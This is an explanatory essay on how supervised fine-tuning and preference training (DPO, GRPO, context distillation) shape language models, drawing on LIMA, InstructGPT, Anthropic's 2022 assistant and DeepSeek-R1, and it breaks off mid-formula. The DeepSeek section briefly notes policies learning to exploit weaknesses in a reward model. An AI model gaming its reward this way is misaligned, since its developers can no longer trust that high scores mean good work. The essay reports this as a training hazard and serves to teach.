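Most of the evidence from LIMA, AlpacaEval and prompting depends on a person or a language model judging which answer is better. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that such judgements can be misleading. They fine-tuned open models on users' conversations with ChatGPT, and crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

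The fine-tuned models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the LLaMA base model did the same 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the version with the most fine-tuning. But their knowledge had not improved. On Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after fine-tuning, while ChatGPT scored 31. In one example, the fine-tuned model explained a machine-learning method in ChatGPT's confident tone and with a similar layout, but the explanation was completely wrong.

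Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found a starker mismatch between accuracy and preference. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 school maths problems with worked solutions. On new problems, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the maths version 46.5%. But GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the LIMA version's answers in 84.4% of comparisons and the maths version's in 0.24%.

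High ratings for LIMA therefore show that 1,000 examples can give a model an assistant's manner, but they are much weaker evidence about whether its answers are correct. In the earlier example, the ratings could reflect the rise from 20% to 98% in questions answered without showing whether the 70% changed.

This weakens the evidence for the hypothesis but doesn't contradict the hypothesis itself. Gudibande and colleagues agree that abilities come mainly from pre-training. Using a larger base model improved their models much more than training on more conversations did, as one would expect if SFT mostly changes style.

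### When more examples keep helping

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested the premise that a few examples are enough. They fine-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, following detailed instructions, or questions that need two facts to answer. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples, roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

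Here P is accuracy, D is the number of examples, and b is a constant that depends on the model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6.

They then asked GPT-4o to classify the mistakes. Models learned the required layout from about 100 examples, and formatting mistakes fell little after that. Mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the researchers added more examples. The hypothesis seems to hold for layout, but a few examples were not enough to get the best results in mathematics.

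The disagreement is partly about what the hypothesis claims. Raghavendra and colleagues take it to mean that a few examples can "saturate" performance, so that further examples add nothing. Zhou and colleagues wrote only that a small set could "sufficiently tune" a model, which leaves room for more improvement.

More SFT examples might have made the models more consistent at using methods they already knew, so steady improvement doesn't prove that SFT taught them mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this, writing that models may improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". The exercises were also specialised, so rising accuracy on them doesn't establish how many conversations a chat assistant needs.

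Gudibande and colleagues' results on Natural Questions also fit both readings. Training on conversations lowered the larger model's score, but training on about 6,000 short factual questions with answers from ChatGPT raised it from 20 to 27. The model may have learned some facts, but it could also have gained by learning to answer in a few words, because the test counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a reference answer.

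The evidence that SFT can teach facts is clearer. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3's pre-training data ended. They fine-tuned two versions of the model on a direct question about each event, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. One version was the base model, and the other had already learned to answer two-step questions about older facts. They then asked both versions questions that needed a further step, such as who that artist's father is.

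| Two-step questions answered correctly | Without the news | After SFT on the news | With the news in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12% | 37% | 34% |
| Model first trained on two-step questions | 27% | 55% | 71% |

The base model's rise from 12% to 37% is hard to explain as selection, because the events happened after its pre-training text was written. SFT put new information into the model, which could sometimes use it to answer questions it had not seen, although it also invented details about the events.

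Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that training on two-step questions makes a model better at absorbing new facts. The scores after SFT on the news don't support this very well, since the two versions gained similar amounts, 25 and 28 points. The scores with the news in the prompt support it better. The base model gained 22 points and the version trained on two-step questions gained 44, so the earlier training seemed to help the model use information in the prompt.

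These results rule out the strict hypothesis that all of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training, but they are compatible with the claim that it comes "almost entirely" from pre-training. A hundred facts are very few compared with what a model learns from trillions of tokens. The researchers also taught these facts deliberately, whereas most conversation examples are not meant to teach new facts.

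### Measuring the length of the adapting program

Many of these disputes depend on loosely defined words such as "superficial" and "capabilities". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces them with a quantity, the length of the shortest program that can make a given model reach a given score on a task.

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score of P on T, using θ, ≥ δ }

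T is the task, δ the target score, θ the model, and P a program that can use the model. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks require a long program without a pre-trained model but only a short one with it.

Nobody can calculate the shortest program length, so the researchers looked for the shortest programs they could find. Some contained a prompt, some contained training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before answering, and some contained a small set of extra parameters to add to the model. Prompting, small training sets and small changes to a model's parameters had been separate arguments for the hypothesis, and program length puts them on one scale.

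The length includes the program's code and data, but not standard software libraries. The program uses the model to compress any text it contains, so text that the model predicts well takes up very little space.

The researchers tested three models on school maths problems, English-to-French translation and following instructions that software can check. They took each model from the end of the first stage of pre-training, before any later stages on selected data. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 solved 72.2% when adapted with a program of about half a kilobyte, most of it ordinary code, and 78.4% with a program of 151 kilobytes.

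The half-kilobyte result is strong evidence for selection. A program that small is far too short to teach arithmetic, so Olmo 3 must have learned nearly all the mathematics it needed in pre-training. The same holds for translation, where a program of similar size raised the smaller Olmo 3's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

The definition also helps explain the results with larger training sets. The program needed to reach 78.4% was nearly 300 times as long as the one for 72.2%, and much longer programs did not improve the score substantially. Zhou and colleagues could therefore be right about most of the gain, which can require little information, and Raghavendra and colleagues about the last few points, which require far more.

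The researchers disagree more directly with Chen and colleagues, and see no reason to limit the word "superficial" to abilities that a model's final layer can use. When they trained only the final layer of the smaller Olmo 3 on school maths, they got neither a short program nor a high score. Other methods produced shorter programs and higher scores.

But a short program can still teach a model new facts. The 100 news events that Raghavendra and colleagues taught Llama 3 would take up roughly ten kilobytes if written out at a sentence each, much less than 151 kilobytes. By design, the definition sets no length at which an adaptation stops being superficial, so it can show how much information a model needed, but not whether that information was a new fact or a hint about format.

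The definition also ignores how long a program runs. The rules of chess fit in a few kilobytes of code, and a program that starts with only those rules can become a strong player by playing millions of games against itself. Its skill comes from the computation. Similarly, a short program could put a language model through a long course of reinforcement learning and give it abilities it didn't have before. The prompts and brief fine-tuning in these experiments are less likely to do this, but a short program doesn't by itself prove that training selected an existing ability.

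The paper's comparison of models before and after post-training (SFT and the stages that follow it) is harder to interpret. Before post-training, the smaller Olmo 3 needed a program of about 600 kilobytes to reach its best score in mathematics. Afterwards, programs longer than about one kilobyte made little difference to its score. The researchers conclude that post-training makes abilities from pre-training much easier to reach.

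Yet post-training also raised the best scores the researchers could find. For SmolLM3, the best result in mathematics rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and no program they tried, including some of several gigabytes, brought the pre-trained model to the higher score. A better program might exist, since failing to find one doesn't prove there is none. SmolLM3's post-training data also included the practice problems that come with this maths test, so part of the rise may reflect preparation for the test. If these two possibilities don't explain the whole gap, post-training taught SmolLM3 some mathematics it had not learned before.

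## Why preference training usually starts from a fine-tuned model

Developers rarely skip SFT and rely on preference training alone, even though a base model already has much of the ability that people see in a chat assistant. The usual argument is that in preference training a model learns from differences between answers, and a base model hardly ever writes an acceptable answer, so there would be little to compare. Researchers call this the cold-start problem.

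It is easiest to see in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm gives each one an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the answer's reward, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and the others get −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

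If a share p of a model's answers is good, the chance that k samples include at least one good answer is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With eight samples, this gives:

| Share of answers that are good | Chance of at least one good answer | Chance of both good and bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% | 57% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 57% |

A model that answers well 0.1% of the time would need about 840 samples per prompt to have the same 57% chance. If SFT raises the share of good answers from 0.1% to 10%, about 70 times as many prompts become useful for reinforcement learning.

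The argument is weaker when people compare answers, because one bad answer can still be better than another. A base model asked for the capital of France might write more quiz questions or an advertisement for shoes. A labeller could judge the quiz questions closer to what the user wanted, and a reward model could learn from that judgement. But the reward model would learn to tell quizzes from advertisements, which is little help in comparing two real answers.

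*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a reward model trained only on answers that language models wrote. In a test question about how US presidential elections work, the reward model gave a much higher score to a fluent explanation with subtle mistakes, written by Anthropic's researchers, than to an answer that admitted not knowing. Bai and colleagues suggest that this happened because the explanation was unlike anything in the training data. If so, the model that writes the answers for comparison partly determines what the reward model can judge.

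The figure of 0.1% is only an illustration. GPT-3 answered one of the InstructGPT paper's sample questions about half the time without fine-tuning. Whether a base model's good answers are too rare depends on the model, the task and the prompt.

### What OpenAI used its SFT models for

SFT models wrote most of the answers that InstructGPT's labellers ranked. Before it had any answers to compare, OpenAI also let customers try early versions of InstructGPT, which were SFT models, and those customers' requests supplied most of the prompts for the later stages.

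InstructGPT's reward model depended less on SFT. The paper's main text describes it as starting from the SFT model, but the appendix explains that the final version started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language tasks, "mostly for historical reasons". Ouyang and colleagues got similar results starting from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model. They did use the demonstrations to shift the reward scores so that labellers' own answers averaged 0.

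All of InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning runs started from an SFT model, so they can't show what would have happened without SFT.

### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and comparisons

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tested preference training without SFT as part of a study of how a developer who can pay for a fixed number of training examples should divide them between demonstrations and preference pairs. They trained more than 1,000 models with budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples. They used 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each budget for SFT and the rest for preference training, usually with DPO.

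Their main models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, and they repeated the experiments on smaller models from the same families. They trained and tested each of four skills separately:

- **Summarisation:** the model shortened posts from Reddit, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with reference summaries.
- **Helpfulness:** the model answered requests to an assistant, and GPT-4o compared its answers with reference answers.
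- **Instruction following:** the model had to obey detailed instructions that software can check.
- **School mathematics:** the model solved word problems from GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With larger budgets, results usually improved as a larger share went to preference pairs. For summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

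These comparisons assume that a demonstration and a preference pair cost the same. When Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce the mathematics data, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a preference judgement $0.0011. Published estimates for human work were $0.50 to $1 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a judgement. They recalculated the results for price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. SFT was the better use of money only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than judgements.

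Skipping SFT worked badly. Applying DPO directly to base models hardly improved the smaller ones on any task. The larger ones eventually got better at summarising and following instructions, but improved only modestly in mathematics.

To see how much SFT was enough, Raghavendra and colleagues fixed the budget at 10,000 examples for Llama 3.1 and used 1,000, 100 or no demonstrations. In mathematics, even a few demonstrations made a large difference. They report that using less than 10% of a budget for SFT first improved results by 15 to 20% on tasks such as GSM8K. Instruction following improved more gradually. KTO, which also trains on preferences without a reward model, showed the same pattern as DPO.

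### What went wrong in mathematics

Raghavendra and colleagues then checked 50 of Llama's answers to GSM8K problems by hand. For each answer, they recorded whether the final number was correct, whether there was any multi-step reasoning, and whether it followed the required layout of numbered steps and a final number.

The prompt asked for this layout, but the base model often gave only a word or a phrase. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, it wrote more steps but still didn't follow the layout properly, and its accuracy hardly improved. When trained on 1,000 demonstrations and then 9,000 pairs, it mostly followed the layout and got many more answers right.

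In one problem, a shopper is choosing between a pair of boots and two pairs of heels. One pair of heels costs $33, the other costs twice as much, and together they cost $5 less than the boots, so the boots cost $104. The base model answered "$200" with no working. After SFT alone, Llama set out the steps correctly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it, and got $94. After DPO alone, it numbered its lines, introduced an x, and then repeated the same meaningless sum over and over. The model with both kinds of training got $104.

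The answer lengths fit this example. Answers averaged 289 characters for the base model, 568 after DPO alone and 446 after SFT and DPO, compared with 457 in the training data. DPO alone made the model's answers longer but did not improve its reasoning.

A shortage of good samples can't explain this failure, because DPO doesn't sample answers during training and the preference pairs already contained worked solutions. A Llama model fine-tuned on 1,000 mathematics demonstrations generated those solutions, so even the run "without SFT" used data from an SFT model.

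Raghavendra and colleagues blame the distance between the base model's short answers and the worked solutions. The DPO loss for a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂ is

−log σ(β × [log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))])

where π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under the reference model, and β sets how strongly training discourages departures from the reference. When the base model is the reference, they argue, DPO tends to penalise the change to step-by-step answers. They tested this by lowering β from its usual 0.1, with 1,000 and with 10,000 pairs. The mathematics results improved slightly, so the pull of the reference model probably explains only part of the problem.

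The DPO loss suggests another cause, which they did not test. It depends only on how likely one answer is relative to the other. If training made both answers a thousand times less likely, the DPO loss would stay the same, while the SFT loss on the preferred answer would rise by 6.9. SFT raises the probability of everything in a demonstration, including its layout. The same model wrote both answers in each DPO pair, so both probably used numbered steps in most cases, and DPO would have done little to make numbered steps more likely. But GPT-4o considered layout when it scored the answers, so some pairs would have taught the layout.

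The demonstrations may also have been better than the preference data. GPT-4o wrote them, and the researchers kept only those with correct final answers, whereas the 8-billion-parameter Llama wrote the answers in the preference pairs. Some of the gain from 1,000 demonstrations could therefore come from learning from a stronger model. In mathematics, even the best split did only modestly better than SFT alone, so the study is better evidence for including some SFT than for adding DPO.

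### A small model that did without SFT

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) found that DPO could do almost as well without SFT. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Accuracy was 89.87% after SFT alone, 89.46% after DPO alone and 90.05% after SFT followed by DPO. They ran each version once, so differences this small may be due to chance.

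Feng and Yang think DPO worked without SFT because the preference pairs contained the same information as the labels, with the correct label as the preferred answer and the wrong one as the rejected answer. When there are only two possible answers, the probability of the correct one is σ(z), where z is its log odds. The SFT loss is then −log σ(z), and the DPO loss they give, which leaves out the reference model, is −log σ(βz). The two losses would be identical if β were 1, and with Feng and Yang's β of 0.2, both losses still push the model in the same direction.

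Conversation is different because an assistant has countless possible answers, and making one bad answer less likely doesn't determine which of the others will replace it. The study shows that DPO can work without SFT when there are only two possible answers, but it is weak evidence that this would work for chat.

### Anthropic's assistant and context distillation

Anthropic's 2022 assistant poses a stronger challenge to the need for SFT. Bai and colleagues write that their fine-tuning "occurs purely through RL". They started from a 52-billion-parameter model trained to imitate its own behaviour under a prompt, a method called context distillation.

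Askell, Bai and colleagues introduced the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Two of them wrote 14 conversations, about 4,600 words in all, between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. With these conversations in its prompt, the base model behaved like the assistant. The researchers judged that without a prompt, the model was very unlikely to keep to a dialogue format or stop at the right place.

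A prompt of that length takes up space and computation every time someone uses the model. Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would avoid this, but it has a different effect from prompting. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a prompt that counts from 1 to 63. Given this prompt, a model predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the same numbers doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text, although it may have become better at continuing a count.

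Context distillation trains the model to behave as though the prompt were there. The loss is

L(θ) = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

where C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. The text can come from ordinary pre-training data. Suppose the original model gives "Paris" a probability of 90% with the prompt and 30% without it, and the rest goes to a single alternative. The loss starts at about 1.15 bits and reaches zero when the new model gives "Paris" 90% with no prompt.

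Context distillation worked about as well as prompting, or perhaps slightly worse, and people preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that, in theory, context distillation can at best match the prompted model. This matters less for a model that will go on to preference training, because it only needs to be a reasonable starting point.

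At first, Bai and colleagues had only the context-distilled model, so crowd workers talked to it and chose between two answers at each turn. They made 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and another 42,000 in conversations where they tried to provoke harmful answers. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to select the best of several answers, usually 16, from the context-distilled model. Workers then compared the selected answers. Later, they compared answers from models trained with reinforcement learning, which the team updated about once a week. Each round gave workers better answers to compare, without any new demonstrations.

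Crowd workers preferred the resulting assistant to the context-distilled model it started from. They also preferred its answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues warn against assuming this would hold in real use. The reward models didn't need SFT on conversations either. They had first trained on public preference data, such as votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit, and on Wikipedia edits that reversed vandalism.

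Anthropic needed only 14 demonstrations rather than thousands. Its model also went through a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning, although Bai and colleagues consider this "much more like simple prompting". Unlike in SFT, the model learned from the probabilities it had produced when prompted instead of from other people's answers.

The two methods can be even harder to tell apart. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a grading model is given an expert grader's comments and then writes its own assessment. The researchers fine-tune the model on these assessments with the comments removed from its input. They call this context distillation, but it is also SFT on demonstrations that the model wrote itself.

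### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek went further with R1-Zero, which had no SFT or context distillation before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on problems with checkable answers. It used a short prompt template with instructions to reason before answering and to mark each part with tags. The rewards came from rules that checked the answer and the tags. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question and used GRPO to train the model on them. Olmo 3's developers later trained a version of their base model in a similar way.

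On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A model with a 15.6% chance on every problem would get at least one correct answer in 16 attempts 93% of the time. The true share would be lower because real problems vary in difficulty, but this base model started far above the 0.1% that makes the usual argument for SFT so strong.

R1-Zero may also have benefited from demonstrations in its pre-training data. DeepSeek says that it used only ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. The data also included a lot of mathematics and code, which DeepSeek says let the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

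But R1-Zero mixed languages within an answer and was hard to read. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand long worked solutions, which it called "cold-start data", before reinforcement learning. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "cold start" differently, for R1-Zero's approach of skipping SFT.

DeepSeek gave different reasons for fine-tuning R1 before reinforcement learning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that the original report cited readability, better performance than R1-Zero, and avoiding an unstable early phase of reinforcement learning. The revised version calls the motivation "primarily product-driven". Users liked reasoning in the first person and in a single language, and the demonstrations gave R1 both.

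Much of this data came from R1-Zero itself. DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero's solutions to thousands of problems and kept those that were correct and readable. DeepSeek-V3, the company's existing assistant, then rewrote them, and people checked the results. The SFT data therefore mainly changed how the reasoning was written.

After this first SFT and a round of reinforcement learning on reasoning, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model again on a much larger set. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives the set's size as about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. A final round of reinforcement learning covered both reasoning and general requests. The table shows scores at each stage for instruction following (IF-Eval), general requests (AlpacaEval), two mathematics competitions, and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

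| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first SFT | After RL on reasoning | After second SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |

The model in the third column is the fairest comparison with R1-Zero, because both went through reinforcement learning on reasoning but only the model in the third column started with SFT. It did better at programming and worse in both mathematics competitions. On CNMO, a Chinese competition, even the final R1 scored below R1-Zero. These results don't support a general claim that SFT gives a better start for reasoning.

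DeepSeek also argues that SFT can limit a model's reasoning, because human-written solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that the model needs to learn. Comparing R1-Zero with R1 is a poor test of this claim, because R1's first SFT set consisted largely of R1-Zero's own reasoning in more readable form.

After its first round of SFT, R1 was far ahead of R1-Zero at conversation. But R1-Zero's low scores on general requests don't prove that reinforcement learning needs SFT to produce a good assistant, because R1-Zero had been rewarded only for correct answers and for using the tags. R1's largest gain on AlpacaEval, from 62.1 to 87.6, came in the final round of reinforcement learning, when DeepSeek added rewards for helpfulness.

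DeepSeek's account of that final round suggests a better reason to use SFT for chat. A program can check arithmetic throughout training, but a reward model for writing has weaknesses that the policy learns to exploit. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek therefore used human annotation to create demonstrations and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps. If reinforcement learning has to be short, the model must be fairly good before it begins.

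### When SFT is necessary

Reinforcement learning needs good answers to appear in the model's samples, and SFT is only one way to make them likely enough. Anthropic used 14 conversations and context distillation, and DeepSeek used a strong base model with a short template. In *R³L* (2026), a model that fails gets guidance and tries again from the point where it went wrong, and training then makes the successful attempt more likely without the guidance. Collecting comparisons doesn't require SFT either, since people can compare answers from a prompted model or a different model. OpenAI found that the reward model also doesn't need to start from an SFT model.

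The case for SFT is stronger when developers use DPO to train a small model on answers that another model wrote. Raghavendra and colleagues' base model ignored a prompt that described the layout. Training on 10,000 preference pairs did not fix this, but training on 1,000 demonstrations did. Even here, the model needs good answers as training targets but not a separate SFT stage, since single-stage methods such as ORPO train on demonstrations and preferences together.

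Demonstrations are hardest to replace when developers want a style of response that the model would rarely produce by itself and that no reliable reward can detect. Developers can easily write rules that reward a model for using the right tags or keeping to one language, but a rule that rewards explaining opportunity cost clearly to a beginner is much harder to write than the explanation itself. A few thousand such examples also cost little compared with a long run of reinforcement learning, which is probably why most developers use SFT even where they could do without it.

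## How the fine-tuned model limits what preference training can change

Preference training usually uses the SFT model twice, as the starting point and as the frozen reference model. Enough training can move the model far from its starting point, but a KL penalty pulls it towards the reference throughout training. Under simplified assumptions, we can calculate each answer's final probability exactly.

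### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a given prompt, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, averaged over answers sampled from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution was known before DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues set out the derivation. Written as a sum over all possible answers, the objective is

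Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β):

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. When we put this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

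β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*.

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a request to explain opportunity cost: an off-topic one, a correct but muddled one, and a clear one. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and β is 1. The table compares a reference model that hardly ever gives the clear answer with one that SFT has taught to give it 10% of the time.

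| Answer | Reward | Multiplier | First reference | Best policy | Second reference | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the subject | 0 | 1 | 70% | 46.1% | 60% | 17.5% |
| Muddled | 1 | 2.7 | 29.99% | 53.7% | 30% | 23.8% |
| Clear | 3 | 20.1 | 0.01% | 0.13% | 10% | 58.7% |

With the first reference, the clear answer still appears only about once in 750 attempts, even though the reward is accurate and the optimisation is perfect. With the second, it appears 59% of the time. The multipliers are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the reference.

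A weaker penalty could make up for a poor reference. With β at 0.25, the clear answer's multiplier is about 163,000, and the first reference leads to a policy that gives the clear answer 49% of the time. But a weaker penalty also magnifies the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, the error multiplies the answer's weight by 2.7 when β is 1 and by 55 when β is 0.25.

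### What this means for SFT data

The example suggests that SFT data should include the kinds of answer that developers want preference training to select, even if the SFT model rarely gives them. A model's average quality before preference training can be a misleading guide to its quality afterwards. A third reference that gives the muddled answer 99.99% of the time and the clear one 0.01% would have an average reward of 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the second reference. After ideal preference training with β at 1, its average would still be about 1.0, while the second reference leads to an average of 2.0. If the reward model can recognise bad answers, including them in the reference does less harm than leaving out good ones.

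Real training can change an answer's probability more or less than the formula predicts. The derivation assumes training can set the probability of each answer separately. In a neural network, all answers depend on the same parameters, so rewarding clear explanations of inflation may also make a clear explanation of opportunity cost more likely. A good answer that is rare in the reference model could therefore gain more probability than predicted.

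It could also gain less, because of the cold-start problem. An answer with a probability of 0.01% has less than a 0.1% chance of appearing in eight attempts, which is about as many as InstructGPT made at each prompt, so the model would probably never receive the reward of 3. Developers also stop training long before it reaches the optimum, partly because the reward model is unreliable.

The effect of DPO depends on which answers are in the preference pairs. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a theorem that a DPO update leaves the probability of a good answer unchanged if the answer is outside the distribution that the pairs come from. The theorem can't hold exactly for a real network, where training on one answer also affects others. But it explains why a DPO dataset needs good answers, since the loss can't directly raise the probability of an answer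 that isn't in any pair.

### From the optimum to DPO

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula for the best policy to remove the reward model. As in InstructGPT, they assume that the probability of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)). The rearranged formula above gives each reward as β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Both answers are to the same prompt, so β log Z is the same for both and disappears when we subtract:

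P(y₁ preferred) = σ(β × [log(π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))])

DPO puts the model in training, π, in place of the unknown π*, and minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over the preference pairs. We can rearrange the loss to show where the reference comes in:

−log σ(β × (m − m_ref))

Here m is log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)), which measures how strongly the model in training favours the preferred answer, and m_ref is the same quantity for the reference model, which is fixed for each pair. The two models are identical at the start of training, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, for every pair, whether or not the SFT model already favours the preferred answer.

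This can be a problem when the reference favours the rejected answer. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with β at 1 in which m_ref is −3, so the reference makes the rejected answer about 20 times as likely as the preferred one. Training has raised m to −1, which still leaves the rejected answer 2.7 times as likely. But m is now 2 above m_ref, so the weight on further updates from this pair has dropped to 0.12 out of 1. Without the reference, it would be 0.73.

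Yuan and colleagues found that such pairs are common. On UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset of about 61,000 pairs, even a Llama 3 model that had already been through preference training favoured the rejected answer in about 45% of pairs. They propose replacing m_ref with zero whenever it is negative. When both versions started from the same SFT model, the final model favoured the preferred answer in 60.4% of held-out pairs with this change, compared with 55.9% with ordinary DPO. These percentages partly reflect length, because a longer answer usually has a lower total probability regardless of quality. But an AI judge, which read the answers rather than their probabilities, also preferred the modified version's answers to ordinary DPO's in 55.9% of comparisons.

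### When no SFT model exists

In the standard DPO procedure, the SFT model generates both answers in each pair, people compare them, and the same model serves as the reference. Developers often reuse public preference data instead, and may not have the model that generated the answers. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues advise making a reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred answers. They did this with Pythia, an open base model, using 170,000 of Anthropic's conversations, whose answers came from an unknown model.

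They say the purpose is to reduce the mismatch between the missing reference model and the one DPO uses. A base model might find both answers in a pair very unlikely, for instance because it isn't used to the format, and its m_ref would then carry little information about which one a competent assistant would give. This fits the poor results Raghavendra and colleagues got from DPO on base models in mathematics.

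*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) tested the advice on a model that takes images and text as input. SFT on the preferred answers followed by DPO trained more stably and reached a lower final loss than either DPO from the original model or a method that added an SFT term to the preference loss. The lower loss is weak evidence of better answers, because each DPO loss is measured relative to a different reference model.

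The advice doesn't quite recreate the missing model, because that model also wrote the rejected answers. Fine-tuning on only the preferred answers produces a reference model that already favours what people prefer, which can make preference training less stable.

### How DPO can make preferred answers less likely

DPO can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected answers while making both less likely. Suppose each starts at 10%, and training takes the preferred answer to 5% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The preferred answer is now 50 times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss has fallen, but the model gives the preferred answer half as often as before. Other answers have gained a total of 14.9 percentage points, and the loss doesn't control which ones.

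*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability moves to answers that are just as good. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the problem to a lack of normalisation in DPO's implicit reward. In the derivation above, Z was the only term that included all the other answers, and it cancelled.

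Razin and colleagues demonstrated displacement with one-token answers. They gave models a statement to agree or disagree with, fine-tuned them on the preferred tokens, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. Training a small OLMo model to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 96% to as low as 27%, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes". When the model was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

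This happens because a language model scores each token by how well the token's vector, a list of numbers, lines up with a vector for the text so far. DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose the preferred token "No" is (−2, 0), the rejected token "Never" is (−3, 1) and "Yes" is (2, 0), where the first number stands for agreement and the second for emphasis. "No" minus "Never" is (1, −1), which points towards agreement. A step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −4, of "No" by −2 and of "Yes" by +2. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained on both.

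Similar answers therefore cause the most trouble. For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with a score based on the model's hidden states, which are its internal vectors at each position in the text:

S = H₁ · H₂ − ‖H₁‖²

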